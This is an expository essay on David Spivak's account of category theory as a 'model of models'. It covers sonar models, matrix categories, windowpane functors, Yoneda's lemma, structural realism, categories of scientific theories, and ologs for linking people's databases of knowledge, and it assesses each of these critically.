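# David Spivak on categories as mathematical models

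## What Spivak means by a model, a category and a functor

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies structures together with the maps between them, such as sets and functions, or geometric shapes and continuous maps. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane invented it in the early 1940s to connect topology, the study of abstract shapes, with algebra. The American mathematician David Spivak thinks it is useful well outside mathematics. In *Categories as Mathematical Models* (2014), a chapter he wrote for philosophers, he presents category theory as "a mathematical model of mathematical models".

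Spivak took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2007 and spent a decade as a researcher at MIT, according to Topos Institute's profile *David Spivak*. He and the mathematician Brendan Fong incorporated the institute, a nonprofit for applied category theory, in October 2019, according to its *Spring 2021 Report* (2021). MIT Press published his textbook *Category Theory for the Sciences* in 2014. He traces his applied work to Mark C. Taylor's *The Moment of Complexity*, which he read in 2007. He recalls in Topos Institute's *A 15-year history of my research program, in 10 minutes* (2022) that the book left him wanting to show that category theory could help people organise an ever more complex world.

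The chapter belongs to a collection that Elaine Landry, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, was putting together by November 2013. That month the mathematical physicist John Baez, another contributor, listed the planned chapters in *Categories for the Working Philosopher* (2013), including Spivak's "Mathematical Modeling". Spivak posted his text online in September 2014 and revised it in June 2015. Oxford University Press published Landry's *Categories for the Working Philosopher* (2017) in hardback on 30 November 2017. The book has eighteen chapters, and its title echoes that of Mac Lane's standard textbook for mathematicians. Peruzzi (2018), in a review also titled *Categories for the Working Philosopher*, called it the first book to bring category theory to a general philosophical audience.

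### Models and their users

Spivak begins by complaining that scientists use mathematics mostly to measure quantities and write equations between them. The ideas they use to decide what to measure, and to work out how one finding bears on another, stay in prose and sketches, which two readers can interpret differently without noticing.

Spivak had made the same complaint at more length in a textbook draft, *Category Theory for Scientists (Old Version)* (2013). Its cover shows a diagram of the scientific method, with arrows from hypothesis to prediction, prediction to experiment, experiment to observation, and observation back to hypothesis. If the arrow from prediction to experiment stands for a function, the same prediction must always yield the same experiment. It doesn't, because an expert has to design the experiment and may design it differently from one day to the next. Spivak therefore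 reads each arrow as a function relative to a particular expert at a particular time. This analysis uses no numbers, but it shows a dependence on the person doing the science that the diagram left out.

For Spivak, a model need not be numerical. One of his examples is a submarine's sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, detects their echoes and shows the result on a screen. The display is the *model*, the crew member who steers by it is the *user*, and the surrounding water and everything in it is the *subject*. To *foreground* is Spivak's term for choosing which observable aspects of a subject to show, and the display foregrounds the positions of things that reflect sound. The *formalism* is the system of marks on the screen, in which the distance between two marks represents the distance between two objects. The display leaves out nearly everything else about the sea, including its colour,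 its temperature and most of what lives in it. The crew have no window to look through, so they rely on the screen to deal with the sea.

Two postulates generalise the example:

1. To model a subject is to foreground certain observable aspects of it, and to formalise those aspects and certain observed relationships between them.
2. A model is valuable to the extent that it successfully mediates the user's dealings with the subject.

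A third idea is that we know a model only by its relationships with other models, and this is the one Spivak wants category theory to formalise.

The first postulate does not require a model to be true or to resemble what it models. A faulty sonar set that shows every rock two hundred metres from its real position still foregrounds and formalises positions, so it counts as a model. It is a bad model under the second postulate, because the submarine hits the rock. A model's value also depends on its user. A display that serves a navigator well may be nearly worthless to a biologist who wants to count species in the same water.

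Spivak's second and third postulates distinguish a model's value, which concerns what passes between user and subject, from its relationships with other models, which are how we come to know the model. A model could do well on one count and badly on the other, but the two are easy to confuse. Barton (2020), in his review *Elaine Landry, ed. Categories for the Working Philosopher*, summarised Spivak as placing a model's value in its interactions with other models.

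Neither postulate specifies which aspects to foreground, which is a real gap, though perhaps an unavoidable one. Kapulkin and Teh, in another review titled *Categories for the Working Philosopher*, credit Spivak with stressing that much of the work of applying category theory is deciding which parts of a theory to treat categorically and at what level of abstraction. There is also no measure for "successfully", and by the end of the chapter Spivak himself asks who decides that a model is adequate.

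The subject of a model can also be an idea. Spivak treats the vector space as a model of flatness, or linearity. A vector space is a collection of arrows from a common origin, and it foregrounds a few aspects of flat spaces: there is an arrow of length zero, any arrow can be stretched by a number, and two arrows can be added to get a third. Laws such as v + w = w + v are the relationships between these aspects. An example of mediation is the motion of a body under no force, which keeps its direction and covers twice the distance in twice the time, as when an arrow is stretched. Since ideas can be subjects, we can also ask for a model of modelling.

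### From matrices to categories

Spivak builds up the definition of a category by relaxing the rules for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers.

A 2-by-2 matrix is invertible if another matrix undoes its effect. Let diag(a, b) denote the matrix with rows (a, 0) and (0, b). Then diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate of a point, and diag(½, 1) undoes the doubling. The product of two invertible matrices is also invertible, the identity matrix diag(1, 1) changes nothing, and multiplication is associative, so (AB)C = A(BC). Mathematicians call any collection with these features a *group*.

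If we now allow all 2-by-2 matrices, some of them destroy information. For example, diag(1, 0) sends both (3, 1) and (3, 8) to (3, 0), and no later multiplication can recover the original point. Such matrices have no inverse, but multiplication is still associative and there is still an identity matrix. A collection with these two features is a *monoid*.

The last step is to allow matrices of every shape, which leaves some products undefined. Suppose A is the 2-by-3 matrix with rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and B is the 3-by-1 matrix with entries 1, 2, 3. The product AB is a 2-by-1 matrix with entries 1·1 + 0·2 + 2·3 = 7 and 0·1 + 1·2 + 1·3 = 5. The product BA is undefined because B has one column and A has two rows, and multiplication requires those numbers to be equal.

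A convenient way to keep track is to think of A as an arrow from 2 to 3 and of B as an arrow from 3 to 1. Then AB is an arrow from 2 to 1, and two matrices compose exactly when the first arrow ends where the second begins. That bookkeeping is what a category adds. A *category* consists of

- a collection of objects (here the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on);
- for each pair of objects, a collection of *morphisms*, or arrows, from one to the other (here the matrices of that shape);
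- for each object, an identity morphism from it to itself (here the square identity matrix of that size);
- a rule for composing any morphism that ends at an object with any morphism that starts there (here multiplication).

Two laws hold. Composing with an identity changes nothing, and composition is associative.

The category still contains the earlier stages. The arrows from 2 to 2 form the monoid of 2-by-2 matrices, and the invertible ones form the group. A monoid is a category with one object, so every arrow starts and ends at the same place and any two can be composed. A group is a one-object category in which every arrow has an inverse.

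This category is also a model in the sense of the first postulate, and like the sonar display it leaves things out. For example, the four items above don't include addition, although matrices of the same shape can be added. Spivak restores addition by requiring that the matrices of each shape form a group under addition and that multiplication distribute over it, so that M(N + P) = MN + MP. He calls this richer structure a group-enriched category. Which of the two to use depends on whether addition matters for the purpose.

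Spivak (2014) explained the definition differently in *Category Theory*, his notes for a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, a few months before he posted the chapter. He wrote that a category is the mathematical formulation of a discipline. The objects are the discipline's recognised forms, the morphisms are its legal moves from one form to another, and an equation between two composites means that two sequences of moves have the same outcome. On that reading, algebra is only one of the things a category can describe. The explanation doesn't establish whether a working science has legal moves as definite as those of matrix multiplication.

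### Functors and the crushed windowpane

A *functor* is a map from one category to another. It assigns to each object of the first an object of the second, and to each morphism of the first a morphism between the corresponding objects. It must send identities to identities and respect composition, so if f followed by g equals h in the first category, the image of f followed by the image of g must equal the image of h in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Theory* notes that Eilenberg and Mac Lane introduced categories only as preparation for functors and for the maps between functors.

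Spivak's worked example has four actions on a windowpane. I does nothing. V is a vertical crush, which flattens the pane onto a horizontal line. H is a horizontal crush, which flattens it onto a vertical line. T is a total crush, which squashes the pane to a point. Doing any two of these in a row has the same effect as doing some one of the four:

| first ↓, then → | I | V | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
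| **I** | I | V | H | T |
| **V** | V | V | T | T |
| **H** | H | T | H | T |
| **T** | T | T | T | T |

The table defines a monoid, and hence a category M with one object and four morphisms. The monoid isn't a group, since crushing the pane can't be undone. The table records only which sequences of actions have the same effect, so nothing in it depends on glass.

To connect the table with geometry, Spivak uses a functor from M to the category of vector spaces, which for this purpose is the category of matrices again. The single object of M goes to the plane. The four actions go to four matrices:

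- I ↦ diag(1, 1)
- V ↦ diag(1, 0)
- H ↦ diag(0, 1)
- T ↦ the zero matrix

The matrices preserve the equation VH = T. The product of diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) has diagonal entries 1·0 and 0·1 and zeros elsewhere, so it is the zero matrix, which is the image of T. The same kind of calculation confirms the other fifteen entries of the table. The equation can also be checked on the pane of glass, with its centre at the origin and its corners at (±1, ±1). The matrix for V sets each point's second coordinate to zero, and the matrix for H then sets the first to zero, which sends the whole pane to the origin.

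The assignment is not a functor if V is sent instead to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and the other assignments stay the same. The new matrix is a kind of crush, since it flattens the plane onto a line, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, as the table requires of V. But multiplying it on the right by diag(0, 1), the matrix for H, gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) instead of the zero matrix. With points written as rows, the new V leaves the corner (1, 1) in place and H then moves it to (0, 1), when it should have landed at the origin. So the equation VH = T holds in M but fails among the matrices. The other fifteen entries in the table still hold, including the product in the opposite order, which is still zero, so a person judging by eye could easily have accepted the assignment.

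In this sense, Spivak treats a functor as a formal analogy. In a later talk, *An attempt to explain category theory to biologists in 15 minutes*, Spivak (2026) described analogy as "similarity of structure across difference of content". The windowpane example fits this description because crushing glass and multiplying grids of numbers share no content, but every equation about the first carries over to the second.

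A functor guarantees that equations between actions also hold between their matrices, but not the reverse. If we send all four actions to diag(1, 1), every equation in the table becomes the statement that the identity times the identity is the identity. This is also a functor, but a useless one, because it no longer distinguishes a total crush from doing nothing. Requiring a functor therefore rules out analogies that break the structure, but not those that discard it. To rule those out, one has to go back to the second postulate and ask what the user needed the model for.

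Functors also describe more familiar models, such as discrete dynamical systems. A discrete dynamical system is a set of states with a rule f that gives the next state. For example, a traffic light has the states green, amber and red, and f takes green to amber, amber to red and red to green. Spivak describes such a system as a functor from time to space. Time is the category with one object whose morphisms are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, composed by addition. Space is the category of sets and functions. The functor sends the one object to the set of states and the number n to the function that applies f n times. Because the functor respects composition, waiting two steps and then three has the same result as waiting five. If the light starts at green, it is red in both cases.

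### What the chapter leaves aside

The chapter's aims are modest. Spivak does not try to prove that category theory is valuable or to formalise any complex scientific idea. His examples are matrices, flat spaces, symmetries and simple dynamical systems, all of which mathematicians had formalised long before. The chapter does not clarify any live problem in a science such as chemistry. Spivak draws on Kant to explain his view of models but says he is making no claims about Kant, so an objection that he has misread Kant would not affect his postulates.

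Spivak takes up one objection, which he attributes to Karl Popper: "A theory that explains everything, explains nothing." If category theory can model algebra, geometry, logic and probability, it may explain nothing about any of them. Spivak answers that it is not a theory of everything but, in the topologist Jack Morava's phrase, "a theory of theories of anything", and that it leaves each discipline to solve its own problems. In the 2026 talk he adds that the same objection would count against mathematics as a whole, and compares category theory to a stem cell, which does no work until it differentiates.

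The comparison is a good reply to Popper, but it means accepting that category theory alone contains no information about windowpanes or the sea floor. Somebody had to notice that a vertical crush followed by a horizontal one leaves a point, and write that into the table, before a functor had any equation to preserve.

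## The claim that a model is known only by its relationships

Spivak's description of category theory as a model of models depends on his third postulate, that "a model is known only by its relationships with other models". His argument in *Categories as Mathematical Models* runs roughly as follows:

1. We never meet a subject directly, only through our own representations of it.
2. Using a model therefore means translating between it and the other models we have.
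3. So we know a model only by its relationships with other models.
4. Category theory formalises such relationships as morphisms.
5. By the first postulate, to foreground and formalise an observable aspect of a subject is to model it. So category theory is a mathematical model of mathematical models.

### Meeting the world through representations

Spivak begins his argument with a passage in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant writes that objects in space and time are appearances with no existence apart from our thoughts. Spivak concludes that the mind is "an economy of models" and that thinking consists of negotiations within it. In the submarine example, a pilot who couldn't connect a dot on the left of the sonar screen with a chart, or with a turn of the wheel, would learn nothing from the dot.

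The argument can rest on a weaker claim than Kant's idealism, namely that people check one representation against another, as when the crew compare the display with the chart. But that claim doesn't justify the word "only". Suppose the display and the chart both place a rock two hundred metres too far north. They agree, and every translation between them works, but the submarine hits the rock. The crew learn of the collision through noise and damage reports, which are also representations, but the rock caused them.

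The example also exposes a tension between two standards the chapter gives for a model's value. Under the second postulate, a model's value lies in how well it mediates the user's dealings with the subject. Later, after quoting Kant, Spivak writes that its value is measured by how easily it interfaces with the other models in our repertoire, so Barton's summary, which places a model's value in its interactions with other models, has some basis in the text. The display and the chart do well by the later standard but badly by the earlier one, which seems the better of the two.

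### A vector as an arrow

The mathematical support for the third postulate begins with the category of vector spaces. Its morphisms are the *linear maps*, the functions that preserve zero, scaling and addition. Category theory describes an object only through the morphisms into and out of it, so it is not obvious how to refer to a particular vector in the plane.

Spivak gets at the vectors through ℝ, the one-dimensional space of real numbers. A linear map from ℝ to the plane has no freedom once we know where it sends 1, because it must send r to r times that vector. The vector (4, 3) therefore corresponds to the map r ↦ (4r, 3r), and every other vector corresponds to exactly one map in the same way. The operations on vectors then become compositions of maps:

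- **Scaling.** The map r ↦ 2r goes from ℝ to itself. If we apply it first and then the map for (4, 3), we get r ↦ (8r, 6r), which is the map for (8, 6).
- **Zero.** The zero-dimensional space has a single point. There is only one linear map from ℝ to it and only one from it to the plane, and together they send every r to (0, 0).
- **Addition.** Spivak says only that this works similarly. One way to do it is to combine (4, 3) and (1, 2) into a map from ℝ² to the plane, (a, b) ↦ (4a + b, 3a + 2b). If we first apply r ↦ (r, r), the result is r ↦ (5r, 5r), which is the map for the sum (5, 5).

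The morphisms thus recover everything that the definition of a vector space mentions.

Spivak generalises using a consequence of Yoneda's lemma. Let X and Y be objects in a category. Suppose that for every object A, the morphisms from A to X can be paired one-to-one with the morphisms from A to Y. Suppose also that the pairing respects composition, meaning that if g is paired with g′, then "h followed by g" is paired with "h followed by g′". Then X and Y are *isomorphic*, which means that there are morphisms in both directions that undo each other.

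To prove this, let u, from X to Y, be the partner of the identity on X. Let v, from Y to X, be the morphism whose partner is the identity on Y.

- We can write v as "v followed by the identity on X", so its partner is "v followed by u". But its partner is also the identity on Y, so v followed by u is that identity.
- The partner of "u followed by v" is "u followed by the identity on Y", which is just u. But u is already the partner of the identity on X. Since the pairing is one-to-one, u followed by v must be the identity on X.

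The proof uses the identity on X, which is a morphism from X to itself. The *structuralism* entry in nLab, an online wiki on category theory and related subjects, likewise describes an object's nature as depending on its morphisms to itself as well as to other objects. Spivak's postulate covers only relationships with other models. The windowpane category has just one object, which therefore has no relationships with others, and the whole table concerns its morphisms to itself. The postulate would fit the lemma better without the word "other".

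### Who chooses the arrows

Kapulkin and Teh called Spivak's case "compelling" and wrote that it essentially depends on Yoneda's lemma. Peruzzi mentioned the chapter in a single clause. Barton gave it a neutral paragraph and grouped it with the handbook-style chapters rather than with those that argue for a specific claim. None of these reviewers objected to any step in the argument.

There is, however, a serious objection to using the lemma as evidence. Spivak says that categories can model only "relationally-determined" subjects, in which an object's relationships to the others make it what it is. He then infers from the wide use of category theory in mathematics that topological spaces, groups, measure spaces and so on are all subjects of this kind. But the lemma holds in every category, so the morphisms determine the objects up to isomorphism whatever objects and morphisms someone chooses.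 Any subject modeled as a category would therefore count as relationally determined.

Whether two objects are isomorphic depends on the choice of morphisms. Consider the interval (0, 1), which contains the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and the whole real line. If the morphisms are continuous maps, the two are isomorphic. The function x ↦ ln(x/(1 − x)) stretches the interval over the entire line, and y ↦ eʸ/(1 + eʸ) brings it back. If the morphisms are maps that preserve distance, they are not isomorphic, because the line contains points five units apart and the interval doesn't. A surveyor needs the second category because distances matter in surveying, but Yoneda's lemma holds in both and so can't be used to choose between them.

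The same choice affects the vector example. The vector (4, 3) has length 5, but a linear map may stretch it to any other length, so the category of vector spaces does not include length. A navigator who needs distances has to add them to the model. We could also keep only the invertible linear maps. There would then be no morphism from ℝ to the plane, so (4, 3) would no longer be an arrow from ℝ, although the lemma would still hold.

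For linear algebra, Spivak's recovery of scaling, zero and addition is therefore better evidence for the third postulate than the lemma is, because it would have failed with a worse choice of morphisms. To get the same support for a theory of heredity, a biologist would have to find morphisms that preserve what matters about heredity, and the lemma doesn't help with that.

### From knowing to being

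Spivak goes further when he writes that relationships make an object what it is, as well as making it known. In a categorical model, he says, knowing an object and being that object are "essentially identical". This claim is fairly harmless in mathematics, where people routinely treat isomorphic objects as interchangeable, but much less so when applied to a rock. The crew may know the rock only as a position relative to the submarine, but it doesn't follow that the rock is only a position.

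Philosophers of science have separate names for the two claims. According to nLab, *epistemological structural realism* is the view that we can know only the world's structure, and *ontological structural realism* is the view that the world is nothing but structure. Landry argues in the volume's last chapter that supporters of the ontological view have drawn conclusions about what exists from their choice of a formal framework. Kapulkin and Teh were persuaded by her related argument that the mathematical structure of a physical theory cannot establish a radical form of this view without appealing to the physical structure of the phenomena. Neither review reports that she applies her criticism to Spivak, but it would apply to anyone who extended his remark from categorical models to the things being modeled.

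A comparison with Spinoza suggests why the extension is tempting. *Yoneda philosophy*, a web note that draws on a 2022 textbook by Rosiak, likens the Yoneda lemma to Spinoza's idea that a body's essence is inseparable from all the ways it can affect other bodies and be affected by them. But Spinoza means all of a body's causal relations, whereas a category has only the relations that somebody put into it.

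### Functors as analogies

Spivak's other justification for the third postulate is the idea that functors are analogies, which he credits to the mathematicians Brown and Porter. His main scientific example is the discrete dynamical system, such as the traffic light mentioned earlier.

Take a tyre that is new, worn or flat. Each year the rule f takes new to worn, worn to flat, and flat to flat. Because a functor respects composition, f²(f(s)) must equal f³(s) for every state s:

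| s | f(s) | f²(f(s)) | f³(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | worn | flat | flat |
| worn | flat | flat | flat |
| flat | flat | flat | flat |

The requirement rules out some sets of forecasts. Suppose a garage took its one-year and two-year forecasts from this rule but its three-year forecast from a brochure, in which a new tyre becomes worn. Applying the one-year forecast and then the two-year forecast to a new tyre would give "flat", while the three-year forecast would give "worn". The garage's forecasts would not form a functor, and the failed equation would show where they conflict.

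But a functor can preserve every equation and still be useless as an analogy, like the one that sends all four windowpane actions to the identity. Accepting only *faithful* functors, which never send two different morphisms between the same objects to the same morphism, would exclude this functor and keep the one that sends the windowpane actions to four different matrices. However, it would also exclude every dynamical system with finitely many states. The tyre functor, for example, isn't faithful, because f² and f³ are the same function although 2 and 3 are different numbers. Choosing a different f wouldn't help. There are only 27 functions from a set of three states to itself, so some of the infinitely many waiting times must share one.

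A model's usefulness depends on what its user wants to know. The tyre model is still useful because the tyre's owner doesn't need to distinguish two years from three once the tyre is flat, whereas someone clearing up after a crushed window does need to distinguish a total crush from no crush.

What a functor loses can also be informative. Weatherall (2015), in *Categories and the Foundations of Classical Field Theories*, another chapter of Landry's volume, compares physical theories by what the functors between them forget. One of his examples, as Barton explains, is the functor from Newtonian to Galilean space-time. Newtonian space-time has a standard of absolute rest and Galilean space-time doesn't, so switching to the viewpoint of a steadily moving observer is a symmetry only of Galilean space-time. By identifying the symmetries that Newtonian space-time lacks, Weatherall can state exactly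 what extra structure it has.

Yoneda's lemma and the functor justify slightly different postulates. Under the lemma, all the morphisms into an object within one category together determine that object. An analogy, by contrast, is a single functor between two categories and may determine neither of them. Spivak acknowledges combining the two ideas, calling his postulate an ordinary-language "hybrid" of them.

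He connects them by treating categories as the objects of a larger category, in which the morphisms are functors, so the lemma applies to categories as well. A functor into a category C from the category with one object and only its identity picks out an object of C. A functor into C from the category with two objects and one arrow between them, besides the identities, picks out a morphism. Other functors recover the identities and the rule for composition, so the functors into C determine C completely.

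This neat answer relies on functors that act as probes rather than analogies. Comparing a crushed windowpane with a category that contains a single arrow doesn't help anyone understand the windowpane. The lemma requires all the functors into C, including useless ones, whereas a scientist translating between two theories is looking for one good functor.

### Theories of everything

Popper's worry about theories that explain everything applies to the argument from Yoneda's lemma. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. The psychologist Alfred Adler's theory could explain both men by feelings of inferiority. Popper considered this ability to fit every case a weakness, because a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen. He contrasted Adler's theory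 with Einstein's, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight and which the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted.

The phrase "a theory of theories of anything" in Spivak's reply originally had a narrower use. In *Theories of anything*, Morava (2012) applied it to his own notes on classifying mathematical objects by their symmetries, which draw on Spivak's work on databases. Morava credits the saying about explaining everything to the mathematician René Thom, while Spivak credits Popper.

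The reply works if we treat category theory as a language. A language forbids nothing itself, but a particular claim made in it can fail, as the garage's forecasts did. But Spivak also cites the theory's "extensive" reach as evidence for the third postulate. If category theory forbids nothing, its reach is no evidence that the subjects it describes have anything in common, so it's hard to see how Spivak can both answer Popper and use that evidence.

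His recent remarks favour the first option. In an interview with Clémentine Laurens (2026) for *What if category theory were a theory of everything*, he called category theory "just a language", but one concise enough to be an invaluable support for thought. In the same article, the MIT roboticist Gioele Zardini takes a position close to the second postulate, saying that engineers won't adopt category theory just because a category describes their problem well, and that they need to see that the description helps solve it.

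### Two other categories of models

*Categories of scientific theories*, by Halvorson and Tsementzis (2015), is also a chapter in Landry's volume, and Peruzzi singled it out for special mention. It deals with theories written in formal logic, where a *model* of a theory is a structure in which the theory's sentences are true. Spivak uses the word in a different sense. Barton explains that a theory has one category built from its formulas and another built from its logical models, and that Halvorson and Tsementzis argue that the second doesn't adequately represent the theory.

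Halvorson (2011), in *What scientific theories could not be*, had already argued against the view that a theory is just a class of logical models, on the grounds that it treats distinct theories as the same and equivalent theories as different. He also found two theories that are not equivalent even though their categories are. Meadows (2024), in *The Halvorson Examples*, gives a new proof that the two theories are not equivalent.

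In one such pair, theory A has an infinite list of predicates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and says only that exactly one thing exists. Theory B adds that if P₁ is true of that thing, then so are all the others. A logical model of either theory is one thing with a yes-or-no answer for each predicate. If the morphisms must preserve the truth of every sentence, there are none between models with different answers. Each category then consists of isolated objects, and both have the same infinite number of them, so the categories are equivalent. But in theory B, the single sentence "P₁ is true" settles whether every other predicate is true. No sentence can do this in theory A, because a sentence mentions only finitely many predicates.

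So even a complete account of how a theory's logical models relate to one another can fail to identify the theory. One response is to relate the theories themselves. In the talk slides *2-categories of theories*, Halvorson (2018) takes translations between theories as the arrows and aims to define what it means for one theory to be equivalent to another, reducible to it or simpler than it. This is closer to what Spivak says about using models than the category of vector spaces is, because the arrows are translations. But someone must first write each theory in formal logic.

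Legatiuk (2021), in *Mathematical modelling by help of category theory*, starts from engineering instead. The objects in his categories are sets of assumptions, with an arrow between two sets when one contains the other. His main example is three theories of a vibrating beam, which share four assumptions, including that the beam has a constant cross-section. Timoshenko's theory needs no others. Rayleigh's adds that cross-sections perpendicular to the beam's axis stay perpendicular when it bends. The Bernoulli–Euler theory adds this too, and also ignores the rotational inertia of the cross-sections. Legatiuk treats the theory with the fewest assumptions as the most accurate.

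He compares assumptions rather than equations because equations can be misleading. Timoshenko's theory can be written as two equations or as one. Conversely, the equation uₜ = a²uₓₓ might describe heat flow or the diffusion of a substance, and nobody can tell which without context.

The beam category also shows how little we can learn from relationships alone. It has three objects in a row, and its morphisms identify Rayleigh's theory as the middle one, as Yoneda's lemma implies. But any three nested sets would give the same category, so someone who knew only the morphisms couldn't tell that it was about beams. That information is in the assumptions, which Legatiuk writes mostly in ordinary language. He admits that comparing such sentences rigorously would require a detailed analysis of their meaning or strict rules for writing them, and leaves the problem to future work.

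## Connecting people's models of the world

Spivak had a use in mind for category theory well before he wrote the chapter, as he explained in his guest post *A networked world* (2015). Taylor's book had made him think that the web had given the planet something like a brain, which would have to make decisions to survive. He reasoned that people can't make decisions together while they disagree about what is happening, so they first need to agree on matters of fact. His examples of such disagreements are global warming and Barack Obama's birthplace.

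Spivak wanted a mathematics of information that would help connect people's models of the world. He decided to treat a person's knowledge as a database, and communication as the linking of databases. Claude Shannon's theory of information didn't suit this purpose, because Shannon deliberately left out what messages mean.

### Wally's address

Spivak (2024), in *All my relations*, a talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence, gave an example of the kind of database he imagined people carrying in their heads. It has a table of dogs and a table of people, shown here with names in place of identification numbers:

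| Dog | Owner | Dog's address |
|---|---|---|
| Wally | Smith | 15 Ash St. |
| Fido | D'Angelo | 201 5th Ave. |
| Buster | Jones | 27 Spring Ln. |

| Person | Person's address |
|---|---|
| Smith | 15 Ash St. |
| D'Angelo | 201 5th Ave. |
| Jones | 27 Spring Ln. |

The layout of the tables is a category. Its objects are the types of thing (a dog, a person, an address, a dog name and a last name), and its arrows link each type to its attributes, as "has as owner" links a dog to a person. The rule that a dog's address is its owner's address is an equation between two paths from "a dog" to "an address", one direct and the other through the owner.

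The entries are a functor from this category to the category of sets. It sends "a dog" to the set of three dogs and "has as owner" to the function that takes Wally to Smith, Fido to D'Angelo and Buster to Jones. Because a functor preserves equations, the two routes must give the same address for every dog. For Wally, both the direct route and the route through Smith give 15 Ash St. Spivak later learned that Rosebrugh and others had already described databases this way.

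Suppose someone changes Wally's address to 9 Elm St. The direct route now gives 9 Elm St. and the route through Smith still gives 15 Ash St., so the entries no longer form a functor. A computer could detect this, but it couldn't tell which entry was wrong. The mistake might even be in the rule, since the tables would be accurate if Wally had actually moved in with Smith's mother on Elm Street.

If someone also changes Smith's address to 9 Elm St., the two routes agree again and the error no longer shows. The false tables are isomorphic to the true ones because they differ only in what they call one address, so the relationships within the tables can't show which version is true. To find out, someone has to go to Ash Street or consult another record of Smith's address that wasn't copied from this one.

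### Ologs

Most people don't know any category theory, so Spivak looked for a way for them to write categories in ordinary language. In *Ologs*, Spivak and Kent (2011) introduced the *olog*, short for "ontology log", a category whose objects are labeled with noun phrases and whose arrows are labeled with verb phrases. Spivak chose the name to echo "blog" because he hoped that people, especially scientists, would publish their concepts as others publish diaries.

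Each arrow in an olog must stand for a function. "A person has as mother a woman" is acceptable, since each person has exactly one mother. "A person has a child" isn't, because some people have no children and others have several. An author can also declare two paths of arrows equivalent, as in the rule about addresses. Spivak and Kent call such a declaration a *fact*.

The word "fact" is misleading, because a fact in an olog is only something its author asserts. Spivak and Kent warn that their rules make an olog structurally sound but don't ensure that it "correctly reflects reality". They imagine an olog that assigns a man and a woman to every marriage, and a reader who objects that some marriages are between two men or two women. They consider this a discrepancy between world-views, not a problem with either person's olog. This attitude is sensible for designers of a notation, but it doesn't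 help people who want to settle matters of fact.

Pérez and Spivak (2015), in *Toward formalizing ologs*, made an olog's authors part of its definition. They noticed that nothing in the earlier paper required the set assigned to "a dog" to contain dogs. They wrote that mathematics can't ensure this, so they did "the next best thing" and required the olog's authors to endorse each entry as an example of its type. The authors must also endorse the concepts, arrows and facts. An olog's connection to the world therefore depends on its authors' judgement.

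### Translating between ologs

Suppose a vet has a smaller olog. A patient is billed to a client, a client receives post at a postal address, and a patient has reminders sent to a postal address. The vet also declares that a patient's reminders go to the client's postal address. One possible translation is:

| Vet's olog | Dog olog |
|---|---|
| a patient | a dog |
| a client | a person |
| a postal address | an address |
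| is billed to | has as owner |
| receives post at | the arrow from a person to an address |
| has reminders sent to | the arrow from a dog to an address |

The translation is a functor because every arrow still joins the right types and the vet's declared fact becomes the dog olog's rule that a dog's address is its owner's address. If we follow it with the functor that holds the dog tables, we get the vet's tables without typing anything in. Wally becomes a patient whose bills go to Smith and whose reminders go to 15 Ash St. If both addresses in the dog tables are false, the vet's tables will be just as consistent but also false.

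A kennel's olog might have the same types and arrows as the dog olog but lack the address rule, because dogs that board there live at the kennel. The translation above would not be a functor into the kennel's olog, since the vet's fact would become an equation that doesn't hold there. A vet who used it anyway would post Wally's reminders to the kennel. The vet can repair the translation by matching "has reminders sent to" with the two-step path from a dog to its owner to the owner's address. The vet's fact then equates that path with itself, which is true in any olog.

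A functor between ologs can still be nonsense, because the equations don't involve the meanings of the labels. Pérez and Spivak therefore also ask for a phrase linking each type to its translation, such as "a patient is a dog", and for authors who endorse it. A vet who also treats cats couldn't endorse that phrase, although the translation in the table would preserve every equation.

### Common ground

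Spivak and Kent thought that one person's olog would rarely fit inside another's, even after translation. They proposed that two people build a third, smaller olog with a functor to each of their own. The vet and the dog owner could share one about dogs that the vet treats, leaving out the cats and any dogs registered elsewhere. The shared olog may not cover everything the two people agree on, since they may not have discovered all of it yet.

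In *Communication Networks*, a 2010 talk, Spivak described how two people could use common ground to exchange ideas. Alice explains a new idea to Bob by attaching it to concepts they already share. Bob may interpret it in terms of his existing concepts, learn it as something new, or reject it because it doesn't fit. For instance, he would reject the claim that the man and woman in a married couple were the same person. When Bob learns something, the common ground grows and the next idea is easier to explain.

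The same scheme works for larger groups. Three people have one olog each, one shared by each pair and one shared by all three. Nine functors connect these seven ologs, each going from a larger group's olog to a smaller group's. Spivak imagined all of humanity as a network of such overlaps. Pérez and Spivak considered pooling everything instead, but then each person would have to see and endorse everyone else's ideas, with less privacy and a lot of clutter. In *A whirlwind tour of category theory*, Spivak (2016) applied a similar principle to academic disciplines, which he wanted to be "distinct towns and bridges" instead of sprawl.

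Spivak and Kent also describe how to combine connected ologs temporarily, work out what their facts jointly imply, and send the results back to each person. Suppose the owner's olog has the rule that a dog's address is its owner's address, and the kennel adds a rule that a dog's address is its kennel's. Together these rules imply that Smith's address is the kennel's. Neither person believed this, and seeing it might help them realise they mean different things by a dog's address.

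However, the combined olog contains no formal contradiction. Spivak and Kent point out that if we assign the same set to every type and the identity function to every arrow, any collection of facts holds. This is the same method as sending all four actions on the windowpane to the identity. A computer would find the conflict only if someone supplied the real addresses of Smith and the kennel.

### Would accurate knowledge attract connections?

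None of this machinery favours true beliefs over false ones, so Spivak relied on what he called a working hypothesis, that people with a more accurate view of the world make better predictions and so get better results. Others notice their success and want to learn from them, which requires finding common ground with them. People who live in "fiction worlds" find it hard to connect with anyone except each other, so they miss out on the benefits. In this way the network would reward honesty and accuracy.

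The hypothesis is plausible where mistakes quickly hurt the people who make them. If a navigator's charts keep leading ships onto rocks, other navigators will soon stop copying them. But the members of a club might all believe that a certain herbal tea cures high blood pressure. Their ologs agree closely, so they have a rich common ground and exchange ideas easily. When a cardiologist tells them that the tea does nothing, they can reject the claim because it doesn't fit their ologs, and leave their ologs unchanged. High blood pressure often has no symptoms for years, so most members won't notice that they're worse off.

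Spivak might reply that the club would remain isolated from people who know more. That seems right, but the members of a large club may not feel isolated, and outsiders judging it by its size and harmony could easily mistake it for a well-informed part of the network.

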